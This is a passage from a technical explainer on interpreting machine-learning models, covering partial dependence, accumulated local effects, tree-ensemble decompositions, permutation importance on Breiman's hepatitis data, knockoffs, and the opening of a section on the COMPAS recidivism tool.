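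It also makes deception possible. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, showed that someone can shift a partial dependence curve in a chosen direction by tampering with the data. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) presents a way to manipulate the curves while keeping as many of the model's original predictions as possible. For example, a modeller who preferred the gentler slope could choose the second of the two toy trees. An auditor who receives only a plot and a test score could not detect this, and should ask for access to the model and compute the curves on independent data.

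### Individual curves

Partial dependence is an average, so it can hide opposite effects. In 2014, Goldstein and colleagues proposed drawing one curve per case, called an *individual conditional expectation* curve. Each row of the toy table is one such curve. With the first tree, the prediction for the San Francisco district stays at 300 at every latitude, while the predictions for the other three districts fall from 200 to 100. With the second tree, San Francisco's curve rises from 200 to 300 while the others fall.

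The Ishigami function from the first section, f(x) = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁, is an extreme case. As x₃ goes from 0 to π, the output rises by 9.7 for a case with sin x₁ = 1 and falls by the same amount for a case with sin x₁ = −1. These opposite effects cancel in the average, so the partial dependence on x₃ is a flat line at 3.5, which makes x₃ appear to have no effect.

Individual curves show that an interaction exists, but not which other input causes it, unless the analyst colours or sorts them by that input. They also still include predictions for impossible districts. At latitude 32.7, for example, San Francisco's curve gives a prediction for a house in the ocean. The analyst can leave out such predictions by drawing each curve only near the district's actual value.

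### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed a different repair, which moves each case only a short way. The method cuts the range of the input into intervals, measures how the prediction changes across each interval for the cases inside it, and adds up the changes. With interval edges z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, and N_k cases in the k-th interval, the *accumulated local effect* at x is

ALE(x) = Σ_k (1/N_k) Σ_i [f(z_k, other inputs of case i) − f(z_{k−1}, other inputs of case i)] − constant.

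The inner sum covers the cases in interval k, and the outer sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains x. The constant makes the curve average zero over the data.

Cutting the toy table's latitudes at 33.7, 34.5 and 37.4 puts one district in each interval. Moving San Diego, Los Angeles or San Francisco from one edge of its interval to the other does not change the prediction. Moving Fresno from 34.5 to 37.4 lowers it from 200 to 100. The accumulated changes from south to north are therefore 0, 0, −100 and −100. Subtracting their average, −50, leaves 50, 50, −50 and −50. Both trees give this curve, because they differ only at places far from any real district.

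Conditional averaging also stays close to the data, but it mixes the effects of correlated inputs. Accumulated local effects avoid this by taking the difference between predictions at the two edges of an interval. If f = x₁ + x₂², the x₂² term is the same at both edges of an x₁ interval and cancels, so the curve for x₁ is correctly a straight line with slope 1. In the neural network experiment, Apley's curves were close to the true effects in all 50 repetitions.

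When f is smooth and the intervals are very narrow, the sum becomes an integral:

ALE(x₁) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | x₁ = z] dz − constant.

For the formula 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlation r, the slope in x₁ is 1 + x₂, which averages 1 + rz among cases with x₁ = z. Integrating this average gives the accumulated local effect, x₁ + (r/2)(x₁² − 1). (For the product x₁x₂ alone, Apley prints r(x₁² − 1), but the definition gives half of that.) At r = 0.5 and x₁ = 2, the slope of this curve is 2, which matches the true average slope among such cases, while the main effect from functional ANOVA has a slope of 2.6. Accumulated local effects are therefore the better choice for showing how the prediction responds to a small change in one input.

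Accumulated curves also require less computation. A partial dependence curve with 100 points needs 100 predictions per case, or about two million for the housing data, while an accumulated curve needs two per case regardless of the number of intervals. On census records of 30,162 people, Apley's accumulated curves took about 9 seconds each, compared with 9 minutes for partial dependence. The two kinds of plot looked nearly identical on those data, so the problem of impossible cases does not always matter.

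Each short step in this method is sound, but a comparison of two distant points adds up steps from different districts, and the total may not describe any of them. The toy curve is 100 lower at San Francisco's latitude than at San Diego's, although San Francisco has the highest prediction of all. The whole drop comes from the Fresno district, and accumulation carries it north to places where latitude may have a different effect. The results also depend on the width of the intervals, because wide intervals bring back unrealistic cases and narrow ones contain too few cases for a stable average.

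Interactions need separate maps, which are easy to misread. In the census example, a boosted model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its joint map for age and working hours leaves out the main effect of hours. For 75-year-olds, the value on the map falls by 0.5 as hours rise from 35 to 80 a week, but the model's score rises by 0.6 once the main effect is included. A reader who looked only at the map could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

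Accumulated local effects add up to f, but their variances don't add up to the variance of f. They show how the prediction depends on the inputs but don't measure how important each input is, so an analyst who wants both from one calculation needs functional ANOVA.

### Taking the trees apart

Trees are easier to decompose than most black boxes because each one uses few inputs. A tree with three levels of questions uses at most three inputs along any path. If no tree in the ensemble uses more than three inputs in total, no term in the decomposition involves more than three. With eight inputs, the decomposition then has at most 92 terms besides the constant, instead of 255.

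A tree that looks like a pure interaction can also contribute to main effects. Suppose a tree adds $40,000 to the prediction for districts that have high incomes and are near the coast, and nothing for any other district. Suppose also that half of all districts have high incomes, half are near the coast, and the two are independent. The constant is the tree's average contribution, $10,000. Districts with high incomes get $20,000 on average and the others get nothing, so the main effect of income is plus or minus $10,000, and the same holds for the coast. For a high-income coastal district, the constant and the two main effects add up to $30,000. The remaining $10,000 is the interaction, which is plus $10,000 when both conditions hold or neither does, and minus $10,000 when only one holds.

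When inputs are correlated, simple averages no longer separate the terms. Bastian and Rabitz group the trees by the inputs they use and combine them to match the trained model. They then use least squares on the data to find the part of each joint term that functions of fewer inputs could supply, and move that part to the lower-order terms.

Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, works on one tree at a time.

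1. Collect all the thresholds that the tree uses for each input, and cut that input's range at those points. For two inputs, the cuts form a grid of rectangles.
2. Assign an unknown number to each interval of each input, and to each rectangle for each pair of inputs that occur together in the tree. By default the algorithm stops at pairs.
3. Choose the numbers by least squares, so that their sum matches the tree's predictions and each pair term averages zero along every row and column of its grid.
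4. Add the results for all the trees.

The averages in the third step use the actual data points, so the algorithm doesn't need to estimate how the inputs vary together. If it includes interactions of every order that the trees contain, its estimates converge on a unique decomposition as the number of data points grows. Computing time grows linearly with the number of data points but exponentially with the depth of the trees, so the method suits boosted ensembles of shallow trees. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which vendors of proprietary software don't always give.

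### A test with a known answer

The Ishigami function can be used to check a decomposition because its true terms are known, unlike those for house prices. With each input spread evenly between −π and π, its nonzero terms are the constant 3.5, the main effects 2.95 sin x₁ and −3.5 cos 2x₂, and the interaction 0.1(x₃⁴ − 19.5) sin x₁. The table compares the exact shares of the variance with those that Bastian and Rabitz recovered from boosted trees.

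| Term | Exact share | Trees with one question each | Trees with up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 31% | 31% | 30% |
| x₂ | 44% | 45% | 45% |
| x₃ | 0 | 2% | 4% |
| x₁ and x₃ jointly | 24% | none possible | 20% |

The deeper trees are nearly right. Their main error is attributing a small part of the interaction to x₃ alone. The single-split trees get the main effects right but cannot represent an interaction, so they leave almost a quarter of the variance unexplained.

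A random forest did badly in this test, and Bénard also found forests harder to decompose than boosted trees. Bénard used a function of six correlated inputs that includes the product x₃x₄. The interaction between x₃ and x₄ has a variance of 0.45. Boosted trees estimated this interaction with a mean squared error of 0.04, and a forest with 0.29, so the forest missed nearly two thirds of the variance. Bénard attributes this to the way a forest builds its trees, considering one input at a time, which makes it hard to find effects that need two.

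Many analysts skip decomposition and rank inputs by a score taken from the trees, such as each input's share of the samples passing through the trees' splits. In this test, that score put x₃ last for the trees with one split each, with 21 percent, but first for the deeper trees, with 40 percent, ahead of 32 for x₁ and 28 for x₂. The exact overall importances, scaled in the same way, are 20, 45 and 36 percent. The score measures how many samples reach an input's splits, not how much those splits change the prediction. It can therefore be large for an input that matters little, and it can change with the depth of the trees even when the function does not.

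### Shares of the variance in house prices

For the housing data, Bastian and Rabitz list every term whose total share is at least 1 percent. The structural share is the term's own variance, and the correlative share comes from its covariance with the other terms.

| Term | Structural share | Correlative share | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 13.5% | 12.3% | 25.7% |
| Latitude | 70.0% | −53.6% | 16.5% |
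| Longitude | 65.9% | −52.2% | 13.7% |
| Latitude and longitude jointly | 5.6% | 1.7% | 7.3% |
| Occupants per household | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Rooms per household | 3.1% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| House age and occupants jointly | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Occupants and longitude jointly | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The negative shares mean that the latitude term usually pulls the prediction in the opposite direction from other terms, above all the longitude term. They don't mean that latitude lowers prices or that the model would be better without it. Bénard's curves for the same data show lower prices towards the north and east. San Francisco is north of Los Angeles, which lowers the prediction, but also west of it, which raises the prediction. If the first effect were −$150,000 and the second +$170,000, the prediction would rise by only $20,000.

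The structural share of 70 percent therefore describes how strongly the model responds to latitude when longitude stays fixed, and the total of 16.5 percent describes what remains after the effects of latitude and longitude offset each other among real districts. Neither is a good measure of how much location matters. A better measure treats the two coordinates as one input and adds their terms, which gives 16.5 + 13.7 + 7.3 = 37.5 percent, more than income's 25.7 percent. The two separate curves also call for some caution, because when two large terms nearly cancel, a modest change in the data or the model can alter both without changing their sum much.

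Income's correlative share, by contrast, is positive, which means its effect tends to go in the same direction as the other inputs' effects. High-income districts therefore tend to have other features that raise the prediction.

The score based on the trees' branching points ranks the inputs very differently from the decomposition. Income comes fifth, behind longitude, latitude, occupants and rooms, while in the decomposition it comes first among the single inputs. Population gets 8 percent of the importance, compared with about 1 percent in the decomposition. After the Ishigami test, there is little reason to trust the score over the decomposition.

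The decomposition's curve for income resembles the partial dependence curve, but those for latitude and longitude differ somewhat, as expected given that the two are correlated. The joint map of latitude and longitude has positive values in the far north and far east of the state. These values are only corrections to the two main effects, so they are consistent with Bénard's finding that prices are lower there. As with age and working hours, a reader has to add the main effects to the map before drawing conclusions about a place.

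The estimated size of the joint term also depends on the method. In Bénard's decomposition, the term accounts for 4 percent of the variance of the predictions. TreeSHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley attributions, gives 16 percent for the same model because it counts part of the main effects as interaction. TreeHFD's longitude curve has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, which is barely visible in TreeSHAP's noisier curve.

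### What the plots leave out

The eight terms in the table add up to 77 percent of the variance, although Bastian and Rabitz report a total of 78. Part of the remainder comes from interactions too small to list. For example, income's share rises from 26 to 32 percent when all its interactions are included, but none of them is in the table. Small terms can therefore matter together even if each one is negligible.

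Two later studies kept all the terms with one or two inputs and reached different results on the housing data. Bénard found that these terms left about 1 percent of the variance of the boosted model's predictions unexplained, and between 0.1 and 3 percent across nine data sets. Ferrere and colleagues found that the terms left 14 percent of the variance of their boosted model unexplained.

Other results from Ferrere and colleagues suggest that much of the 14 percent comes from error in their estimator rather than from interactions among three or more inputs. They also decomposed an explainable boosting machine, which is a sum of one-input and two-input terms, and a neural additive model, which adds up one curve per input. A perfect method would have recovered all of the variance in both cases, but theirs recovered 89 percent for the first and 94 percent for the second. Their estimator builds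 its terms from smooth polynomials, which probably follow the abrupt steps of trees less well than TreeHFD's grids do. The two boosted models were not identical, however, so the difference between 14 and 1 percent is not an exact measure of the estimator's error.

Ferrere and colleagues accept that their estimator could be better, but argue that an explanation should not aim for 100 percent because the last few percent are mostly noise the model has picked up. This is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about the housing market, but less so for someone who wants to know how the model values a particular home, since the noise affects that valuation as much as anything else does.

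Even a small missing share of the variance can mean a large difference in dollars. Suppose the model's predictions have a standard deviation of $100,000. If the plotted terms miss 14 percent of the variance, their sum typically differs from the prediction by √0.14 × $100,000, or about $37,000. If they miss 1 percent, the typical difference is still $10,000. Some districts will have much larger differences, and the overall percentage can't be used to identify them. Such plots can show that income raises predictions or that the Bay Area is expensive, but a lender or tax office that uses them to justify a single valuation should first compare their sum with the model's prediction for that case.

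An analyst can also remove the mismatch between the plots and the model by predicting with the plotted terms and discarding the original trees. The plots then describe the new model completely, and its test error shows how much accuracy the simplification loses.

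## Survival in hepatitis: measuring how much an input matters

The shares of variance in the housing example describe a model's predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. When the data include the true outcomes, an analyst can instead measure how much an input helps to predict them correctly. Breiman used this kind of importance to argue that a black box can be more informative than a readable formula. His main example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died and 123 survived. Each record has 19 inputs, which he identifies only by number.

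### Two rankings of the same inputs

Breiman compared a random forest with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. He set aside a random tenth of the patients, fitted each model to the rest, and counted each model's wrong predictions for the patients he had set aside. He did this 100 times and averaged the results. The last column below converts his error rates into numbers of patients.

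| Method | Inputs | Error rate | Wrong out of 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | none | 20.6% | 32 |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4% | 27 |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% | 35 |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% | 24 |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% | 30 |
| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3% | 19 |
| Random forest | 12 or 17 alone | 14.3% | 22 |

The usual way to rank inputs in a logistic regression is to divide each coefficient by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Inputs 7 and 11 ranked highest, but a regression with only these two did worse than predicting survival for everyone.

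The forest's permutation importance was highest for inputs 12 and 17. A forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3 percent, and using both did no better. Breiman concluded that either input alone provides "virtually all" of the predictive capability. This slightly overstates the result, because one input lowers the error by 6.3 points from the 20.6 percent baseline, while all 19 lower it by 8.3. One input therefore provides about three quarters of the improvement.

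### Shuffling one column

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one input no longer carries information about the case. The analyst shuffles that input's values among the cases and keeps everything else the same, including the model. Suppose a rule predicts death when a blood test result is below 3.

| Patient | Test | Outcome | Prediction | Shuffled test | New prediction |
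|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | died | dies | 4.2 | survives (wrong) |
| 2 | 2.6 | died | dies | 2.8 | dies |
| 3 | 2.8 | survived | dies (wrong) | 4.4 | survives |
| 4 | 3.9 | survived | survives | 2.1 | dies (wrong) |
| 5 | 4.2 | survived | survives | 3.9 | survives |
| 6 | 4.4 | survived | survives | 2.6 | dies (wrong) |

1. Count the errors with the real values. There is one, so the error rate is 1/6.
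2. Shuffle the test results among the patients.
3. Apply the same rule again. It now makes three errors, a rate of 3/6.
4. Subtract. The importance of the test is 3/6 − 1/6 = 1/3.
5. Repeat with other shuffles and average the results. Here the average over all possible shuffles is also 1/3.

Shuffling the patients' ages would change nothing, because the rule does not use age, so the importance of age is zero.

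Each tree in a random forest is trained on a bootstrap sample, which has as many patients as the full data set, drawn at random with repeats allowed. Each sample leaves out about 37 percent of the patients, who can serve as test cases for that tree. Breiman shuffled each input's values among each tree's left-out patients and reported the percentage increase in the whole forest's error.

He also shuffled inputs in the logistic regression, and there neither input 12 nor input 17 ranked in the top three. The same measure on the same patients gave different rankings for different models because permutation importance shows how much a particular model relies on each input.

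### Inputs that stand in for each other

Inputs 12 and 17 are highly correlated, and Breiman found that the forest's estimated probability of death changes in nearly the same way with each. Either can largely replace the other as a predictor, so any ranking of their importance is hard to interpret.

When two inputs are strongly correlated, deleting one and refitting the model barely changes the error, because the other carries much of the same information. Both therefore look dispensable. In a regression, it is hard to separate their effects, so both coefficients become more uncertain. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors in a two-input linear regression are 2.3 times as large as with independent inputs, which lowers both inputs in a ranking by coefficient divided by standard error. A procedure that selects a few inputs tends to keep only one of the pair, as the lasso does with correlated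 genes, and a slightly different sample can reverse the choice.

Breiman used this last effect to explain an earlier puzzle. Peter Gregory of Stanford Medical School had analysed the same patients and chosen inputs 6, 12, 14 and 19. Persi Diaconis and Brad Efron then repeated a similar selection on 500 bootstrap samples. None of the four inputs was selected in more than 60 percent of the samples, and Diaconis and Efron warned against taking the selection too seriously. Breiman replied that 12 and 17 were each sometimes selected in place of the other, and that one or the other was present in seven of the ten selections that Diaconis and Efron had printed.

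Efron's comment on the paper reports that, in the full experiment, input 12 or 17 appeared in 60 percent of the samples and input 19 in 59 percent. If substitution fully explained the instability, at least one of inputs 12 and 17 should have appeared in nearly every sample. Substitution therefore explains only part of the instability, and the importance of input 19 remains an open question.

Substitution does not fully explain the regression's poor ranking either, because little changed when Breiman deleted input 12 or 17. A more likely problem is that the regression had to estimate 19 coefficients from only 32 deaths. It made fewer errors with input 12 alone than with all 19 inputs.

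### Four questions about importance

The hepatitis analysis mixes several meanings of importance. An analyst can ask:

1. How much does the error rise if the input's values are shuffled among all cases?
2. How much does it rise if they are shuffled only among cases with the same values of the other inputs?
3. How much does it rise if the model is refitted without the input?
4. How much does the error fall if a model uses this input alone, compared with using none?

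Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, use a study of hospitals to illustrate why the other inputs matter. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also had more deaths, so the complication rate predicts mortality when used alone. But hospitals that treat sicker patients have more of both. Among patients who were similarly ill, complications were not associated with mortality. The complication rate is therefore important by the fourth question but not by the second.

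A small formula shows how far apart the answers can be. Let

y = x₁ + x₂ + ε,

where x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with correlation 0.9 and ε is random noise with variance 1. Suppose the model has learned f = x₁ + x₂ exactly, so its average squared error is 1.

*Shuffling x₁* replaces it with an unrelated value x₁′. The prediction changes by x₁′ − x₁, whose average square is 1 + 1 = 2, so the error rises by 2.

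*Shuffling x₁ given x₂* changes x₁ much less. Among cases with the same x₂, the variance of x₁ is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The average squared difference between two such values is twice that, so the error rises by 0.38.

*Refitting without x₁* lets the model use x₂ to estimate x₁. The best estimate is 0.9x₂, so the new model is 1.9x₂. Its only error is the part of x₁ that x₂ cannot predict, which has variance 0.19.

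The model using x₁ alone is 1.9x₁, with an error of 1.19. A model with no inputs has an error of 4.8, so x₁ lowers the error by 3.61.

The last column in the table below is for a learner that keeps only one of two similar inputs and happens to keep x₁.

| Importance of x₁ | r = 0, f = x₁ + x₂ | r = 0.9, f = x₁ + x₂ | r = 0.9, f = 1.9x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 2 | 2 | 7.22 |
| Shuffled given x₂ | 2 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
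| Refitted without it | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Used alone | 1 | 3.61 | 3.61 |

With independent inputs, the four answers differ only by a factor of two, because a shuffled value is a worse substitute than a best guess. With correlated inputs, x₁ can look almost indispensable or almost worthless, and each answer is correct for its own question. The last column shows zero because a learner refitted without x₁ uses x₂ instead and does equally well. Shuffling measures how much one fitted model relies on an input, while refitting measures how well a learner can do without it. This difference matters because many models can be about equally accurate.

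None of the first three measures, applied to one input at a time, shows how much the pair matters. Refitting without x₁ alone or x₂ alone worsens performance by 0.19, but refitting without both worsens it by 3.8. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs together and then refit. For the hepatitis data, this would mean refitting the forest without inputs 12 and 17. Breiman doesn't report this result in his paper, although he notes in his reply to Efron that deleting both members of a correlated pair may lower accuracy considerably.

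### Bias from categories and from correlation

Importance scores from forests can also be wrong because they depend on how many different values an input can take. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 120 cases, somewhat fewer than in the hepatitis data, with five inputs unrelated to the outcome. One input was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Gini importance, which adds up how much the splits on an input improve the separation of the outcomes, still favoured the continuous input and those with many categories. Permutation importance was close to zero on average for all five, as it should be, but it varied most for the input with 20 categories, so a useless input could easily come first in a single analysis.

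They then made the two-category input informative by setting the probability of the outcome to 40 percent in one category and 60 percent in the other. The standard forest ranked this input first in only 41 percent of 1,000 simulations, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. A forest that used a fairer splitting rule and drew its samples without repeats ranked it first in 73 percent. When the probabilities were 30 and 70 percent, the standard forest ranked it first in 93 percent of simulations and the other forest in 99 percent.

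The main cause is the number of ways to split an input. Two categories allow one split, four allow seven, and twenty allow 524,287, so an input with many categories has far more chances to produce a good split by luck. Drawing cases with repeats makes this worse, because the duplicates strengthen accidental patterns. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, later corrected the Gini score for the number of categories with little extra computation.

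Correlation between inputs causes a separate bias. In their 2008 simulation, Strobl and colleagues used twelve inputs, the first four correlated with one another at 0.9. The first four coefficients were 5, 5, 2 and 0, and the next four were −5, −5, −2 and 0, so each correlated input had an independent counterpart with a coefficient of the same size. Permutation importance was far too high for the correlated inputs. Part of the reason is that a tree's first split is chosen by evaluating inputs one at a time, and the fourth input appears useful at that stage because it is correlated with the first two.

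They proposed a conditional version that works inside each tree. It divides the cases into cells at the tree's cut points on the correlated inputs, then shuffles the values of the input being scored only within each cell. This brought the scores much closer to the true pattern, although correlated inputs with small or zero coefficients still scored too high. On real data about which protein fragments bind to a target (310 sequences, 104 inputs), the new scores moved one input from eleventh place to seventh. Two of the inputs that had ranked above it were correlated with influential inputs.

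Recent studies disagree on how serious the bias is. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) finds that, with Gini-type scores, pure noise inputs can rank highest when some inputs are much more correlated than others. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports that irrelevant inputs received negligible scores in most tests at a correlation of 0.9. Some neural networks and nearest-neighbour models gave them small positive scores, but well below those of the relevant inputs. The size of the bias therefore depends on the score, the model and the pattern of correlation, and analysts should check it on simulated data that resemble their own.

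### Shuffling and extrapolation

In the formula above, shuffling x₁ raises the error by 2 whether or not the inputs are correlated, so correlation does not inflate the score when the model is exactly right. Hooker and Mentch argue that the inflation comes from a fitted model's predictions for unrealistic cases, like the districts in the sea. For example, if the data also include sex, shuffling pregnancy status produces records of pregnant men.

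They tested the argument with ten inputs. The first five had coefficients of 1, and the ninth had a coefficient of 1.2. With 2,000 cases and independent inputs, linear models, random forests and neural networks all ranked the inputs correctly. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above the ninth. The linear models still ranked them correctly, because a straight line fitted to linear data stays accurate outside the range of the data.

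In a simpler simulation with a forest, the output depends only on x₁, but x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Shuffling x₂ produces cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂, where there are hardly any data. Each tree bases its predictions for these cases on a region that does contain data, and some trees use cases where both inputs are high. The prediction then changes with x₂, so x₂ appears to matter. Neural networks can also make a shuffled input look important, but because their predictions in the empty regions vary widely from one fit to the next.

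In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when its values were shuffled after training, but low when Hooker and Mentch shuffled them before training and fitted a new forest. Someone choosing inputs by the first method might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which ranked higher by the second.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a way to shuffle without creating unrealistic cases.

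1. Replace each value with the point at the same rank on a normal curve.
2. Predict the input from the other inputs, and calculate the leftover part for each case.
3. Shuffle the leftovers among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

If a normal distribution describes the dependence among the ranks, the new cases follow the same distribution as the old ones, and the shuffled value is never outside the observed range.

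Their results for Boston house prices, from data with 506 entries and 13 inputs, show how large the errors can be. In a linear regression with interaction terms, shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220. Predicting the average price every time would give an error of only about 84. Restricted shuffling raised the error by 0.72, while another restricted method, which uses artificial copies of the inputs called knockoffs, raised it by 54, so the remedies can also disagree widely. The random forest was much less affected, which makes sense because it averages observed prices and so cannot predict a price outside their range.

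Restricted shuffling also measures something different, conditional importance, which Borgonovo and colleagues treat as the correct measure. In the ten-input test, the first input's true conditional importance falls from 0.167 without correlation to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. It then ranks below the seventh input, which has a true value of 0.044 but only half the coefficient. This ranking is right for someone deciding whether to pay for another measurement, but misleading for someone who wants to know how strongly the formula responds to the input.

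### What a confidence interval must include

An importance score also needs a measure of its uncertainty. Strobl and colleagues advise repeating the calculation with several random seeds, since each run shuffles differently. This shows whether the score depends on the shuffling, but it doesn't measure the larger uncertainty from studying only one sample of patients.

Repeated splitting of the data, as in Breiman's 100 runs, does not solve the problem. Any two runs share most of their training patients, so they are far from independent. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for importance measures, warns that intervals that ignore this overlap are not valid for inference. It offers a correction by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio, which replaces the usual factor 1/J in the variance of an average over J runs with

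1/J + (number of test cases)/(number of training cases).

For 100 runs, each holding out a tenth of the patients, the factor rises from 0.01 to about 0.12, which makes the interval about 3.5 times as wide. Even the corrected intervals do not always have their stated coverage.

Correlated inputs make confidence intervals less reliable. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) tests intervals that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. They did so in 91 to 96 percent of simulations for independent inputs, but in only 77 and 70 percent for two correlated inputs. The model did not use one of the correlated inputs, just as the mortality model did not use body mass index, but that input still had a true conditional importance of 1.28. A confidence interval well above zero therefore does not prove that the model uses an input.

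Refitting can also mislead us about whether an input is related to the outcome. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, describe a test that fits one forest to the original data and another to data with one input shuffled, and compares their predictions. Both forests have the same number of inputs, so that number alone cannot explain a difference in predictions. But adding many columns of pure noise sometimes makes a forest more accurate, because it makes the trees less alike and limits overfitting. Such a test can then correctly find that the noise improves prediction, even though the noise is unrelated to the outcome.

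Knowledge of the subject can make it easier to measure how much an input matters. In a study of tree swallow migration with 25,727 observations, daily maximum temperature was closely tied to the date, so shuffling it would have created warm December days. The researchers replaced it with the difference from the usual temperature for that place and date. They then found strong evidence that temperature affected the predictions in four of six wildlife refuges.

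### Knockoffs and the limits of testing

Someone who wants a list of relevant inputs may care most about how many of those listed are irrelevant. Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 to limit such errors. A knockoff is an artificial copy of an input, made without looking at the outcome. It must relate to the other inputs exactly as the original does, so that swapping the two leaves the joint distribution of the inputs unchanged.

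The analyst fits a model to all the inputs and knockoffs and subtracts each knockoff's importance from that of its original. An irrelevant input is as likely to lose this comparison as to win it. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. To keep the expected proportion of false entries below q, the standard method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

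(1 + number of differences at or below −t) / (number at or above t) ≤ q.

With q = 10 percent, the list must be empty or have at least ten entries, because the numerator is 1 even when there are no negative differences. The method therefore suits a search through thousands of genes better than the hepatitis data, where perhaps two or three of 19 inputs matter. It also works less well when two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are near-duplicates. The knockoff of x₁ must be as closely correlated with x₂ as x₁ is, so it is hard to tell from x₁.

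Knockoffs also require the joint distribution of the inputs, which analysts usually have to estimate. No method can avoid assumptions entirely. Roughly, an input X has no importance given the other inputs Z when X and the outcome Y are conditionally independent, meaning that X provides no further information about Y once Z is known. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that conditional independence cannot be tested without assumptions when Z is continuous. If a test has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm under every conditionally independent distribution, then however large the sample, its chance of detecting any real dependence is also at most 5 percent, no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5 percent of the time.

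When Z is continuous, no two cases have exactly the same Z, so the analyst can't compare different values of X while holding Z fixed. An apparent effect of X could always come from some very complicated effect of Z. If Z has only a few possible values, the analyst can group cases by Z and test within each group. But 18 yes-or-no inputs already make 262,144 groups, far too many for 155 patients. A valid test is also possible if the distribution of X given Z is known, as it can be when an experimenter assigns X at random.

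Shah and Peters offer a practical alternative, which is to predict X from Z and Y from Z and then check whether the two sets of errors are correlated. The test is reliable if both predictions are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors in estimating the true averages shrinks faster than 1/N. It can miss a dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated. The theorem does not apply to testing whether an input on its own is related to the outcome. Shuffling gives a valid test of that without assumptions about the shape of the relationship.

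Current guidance is therefore to start with the question being asked. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, stress that results from different methods mean different things. *Null importance* (2026) classifies methods by what a score of zero would mean, and advises choosing by the scientific question, the available data and which assumptions are credible. A developer checking which inputs a model relies on can shuffle their values, provided the shuffled cases are realistic. A hospital deciding whether to stop an expensive test should refit the model without it. A researcher looking for an input's effect beyond that of the other inputs needs a conditional method and has to defend its assumptions.

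### Accurate information from 155 patients

Breiman drew a general lesson from the hepatitis data and two other examples: "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." He held that more accurate models give more reliable information about the process behind the data.

The evidence from the hepatitis patients is thin. The forest was right for about eight more patients than the regression was. The strength of that evidence depends on how many patients only one model got right, which the paper does not report. If there were eight, all in the forest's favour, two equally good models would produce a split that uneven less than 1 percent of the time. If there were 20, with 14 in the forest's favour and 6 in the regression's, they would produce a split at least that uneven about 12 percent of the time. Breiman also chose inputs 12 and 17 and checked them on the same 155 patients,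 which tends to make the chosen inputs look better than they would on new patients.

Checking the error rates revealed that inputs 7 and 11 were a bad choice, but an accurate model can still have poor importance scores. In the Boston data, the linear regression with interactions was the most accurate of the three models on the test set, explaining 92 percent of the variance against 80 percent for the forest, but its permutation scores were by far the most distorted.

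The contrast between information and interpretability is also weaker than Breiman suggests. The forest identified input 12 as important, and a logistic regression on that input alone misclassified about 24 patients, compared with 19 for the full forest. A doctor could easily understand that regression. With so few patients, it is unclear whether the forest's advantage of about five patients would hold in a new sample.

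## Recidivism scores: many accurate models, different explanations

Breiman could shuffle the inputs of his random forest because he had built it, but outsiders who want to know which inputs affect a secret model's predictions have to work it out from its outputs. COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that US courts have used in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It scores people from 1 to 10 on their risk of recidivism (committing another crime), with a separate score for violent crime. Scores of 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

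Northpointe (now called equivant), the company that makes COMPAS, has named some of the factors behind its scores, such as education and employment, but does not publish the formula. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that the scores come from 137 questions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. The COMPAS documentation describes a weighted sum of two ages and a few subscales, such as history of violence. People could read this formula if they had the weights.

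### ProPublica's approximation

In 2016, ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression fitted to 6,172 of these defendants. The regression predicts whether COMPAS rated a person medium or high risk instead of low, not whether the person will commit another crime, so it is a readable approximation of COMPAS. Its inputs are race, sex, age in three bands, the number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person was arrested again within two years.

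A person's coefficients add up to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a higher score.

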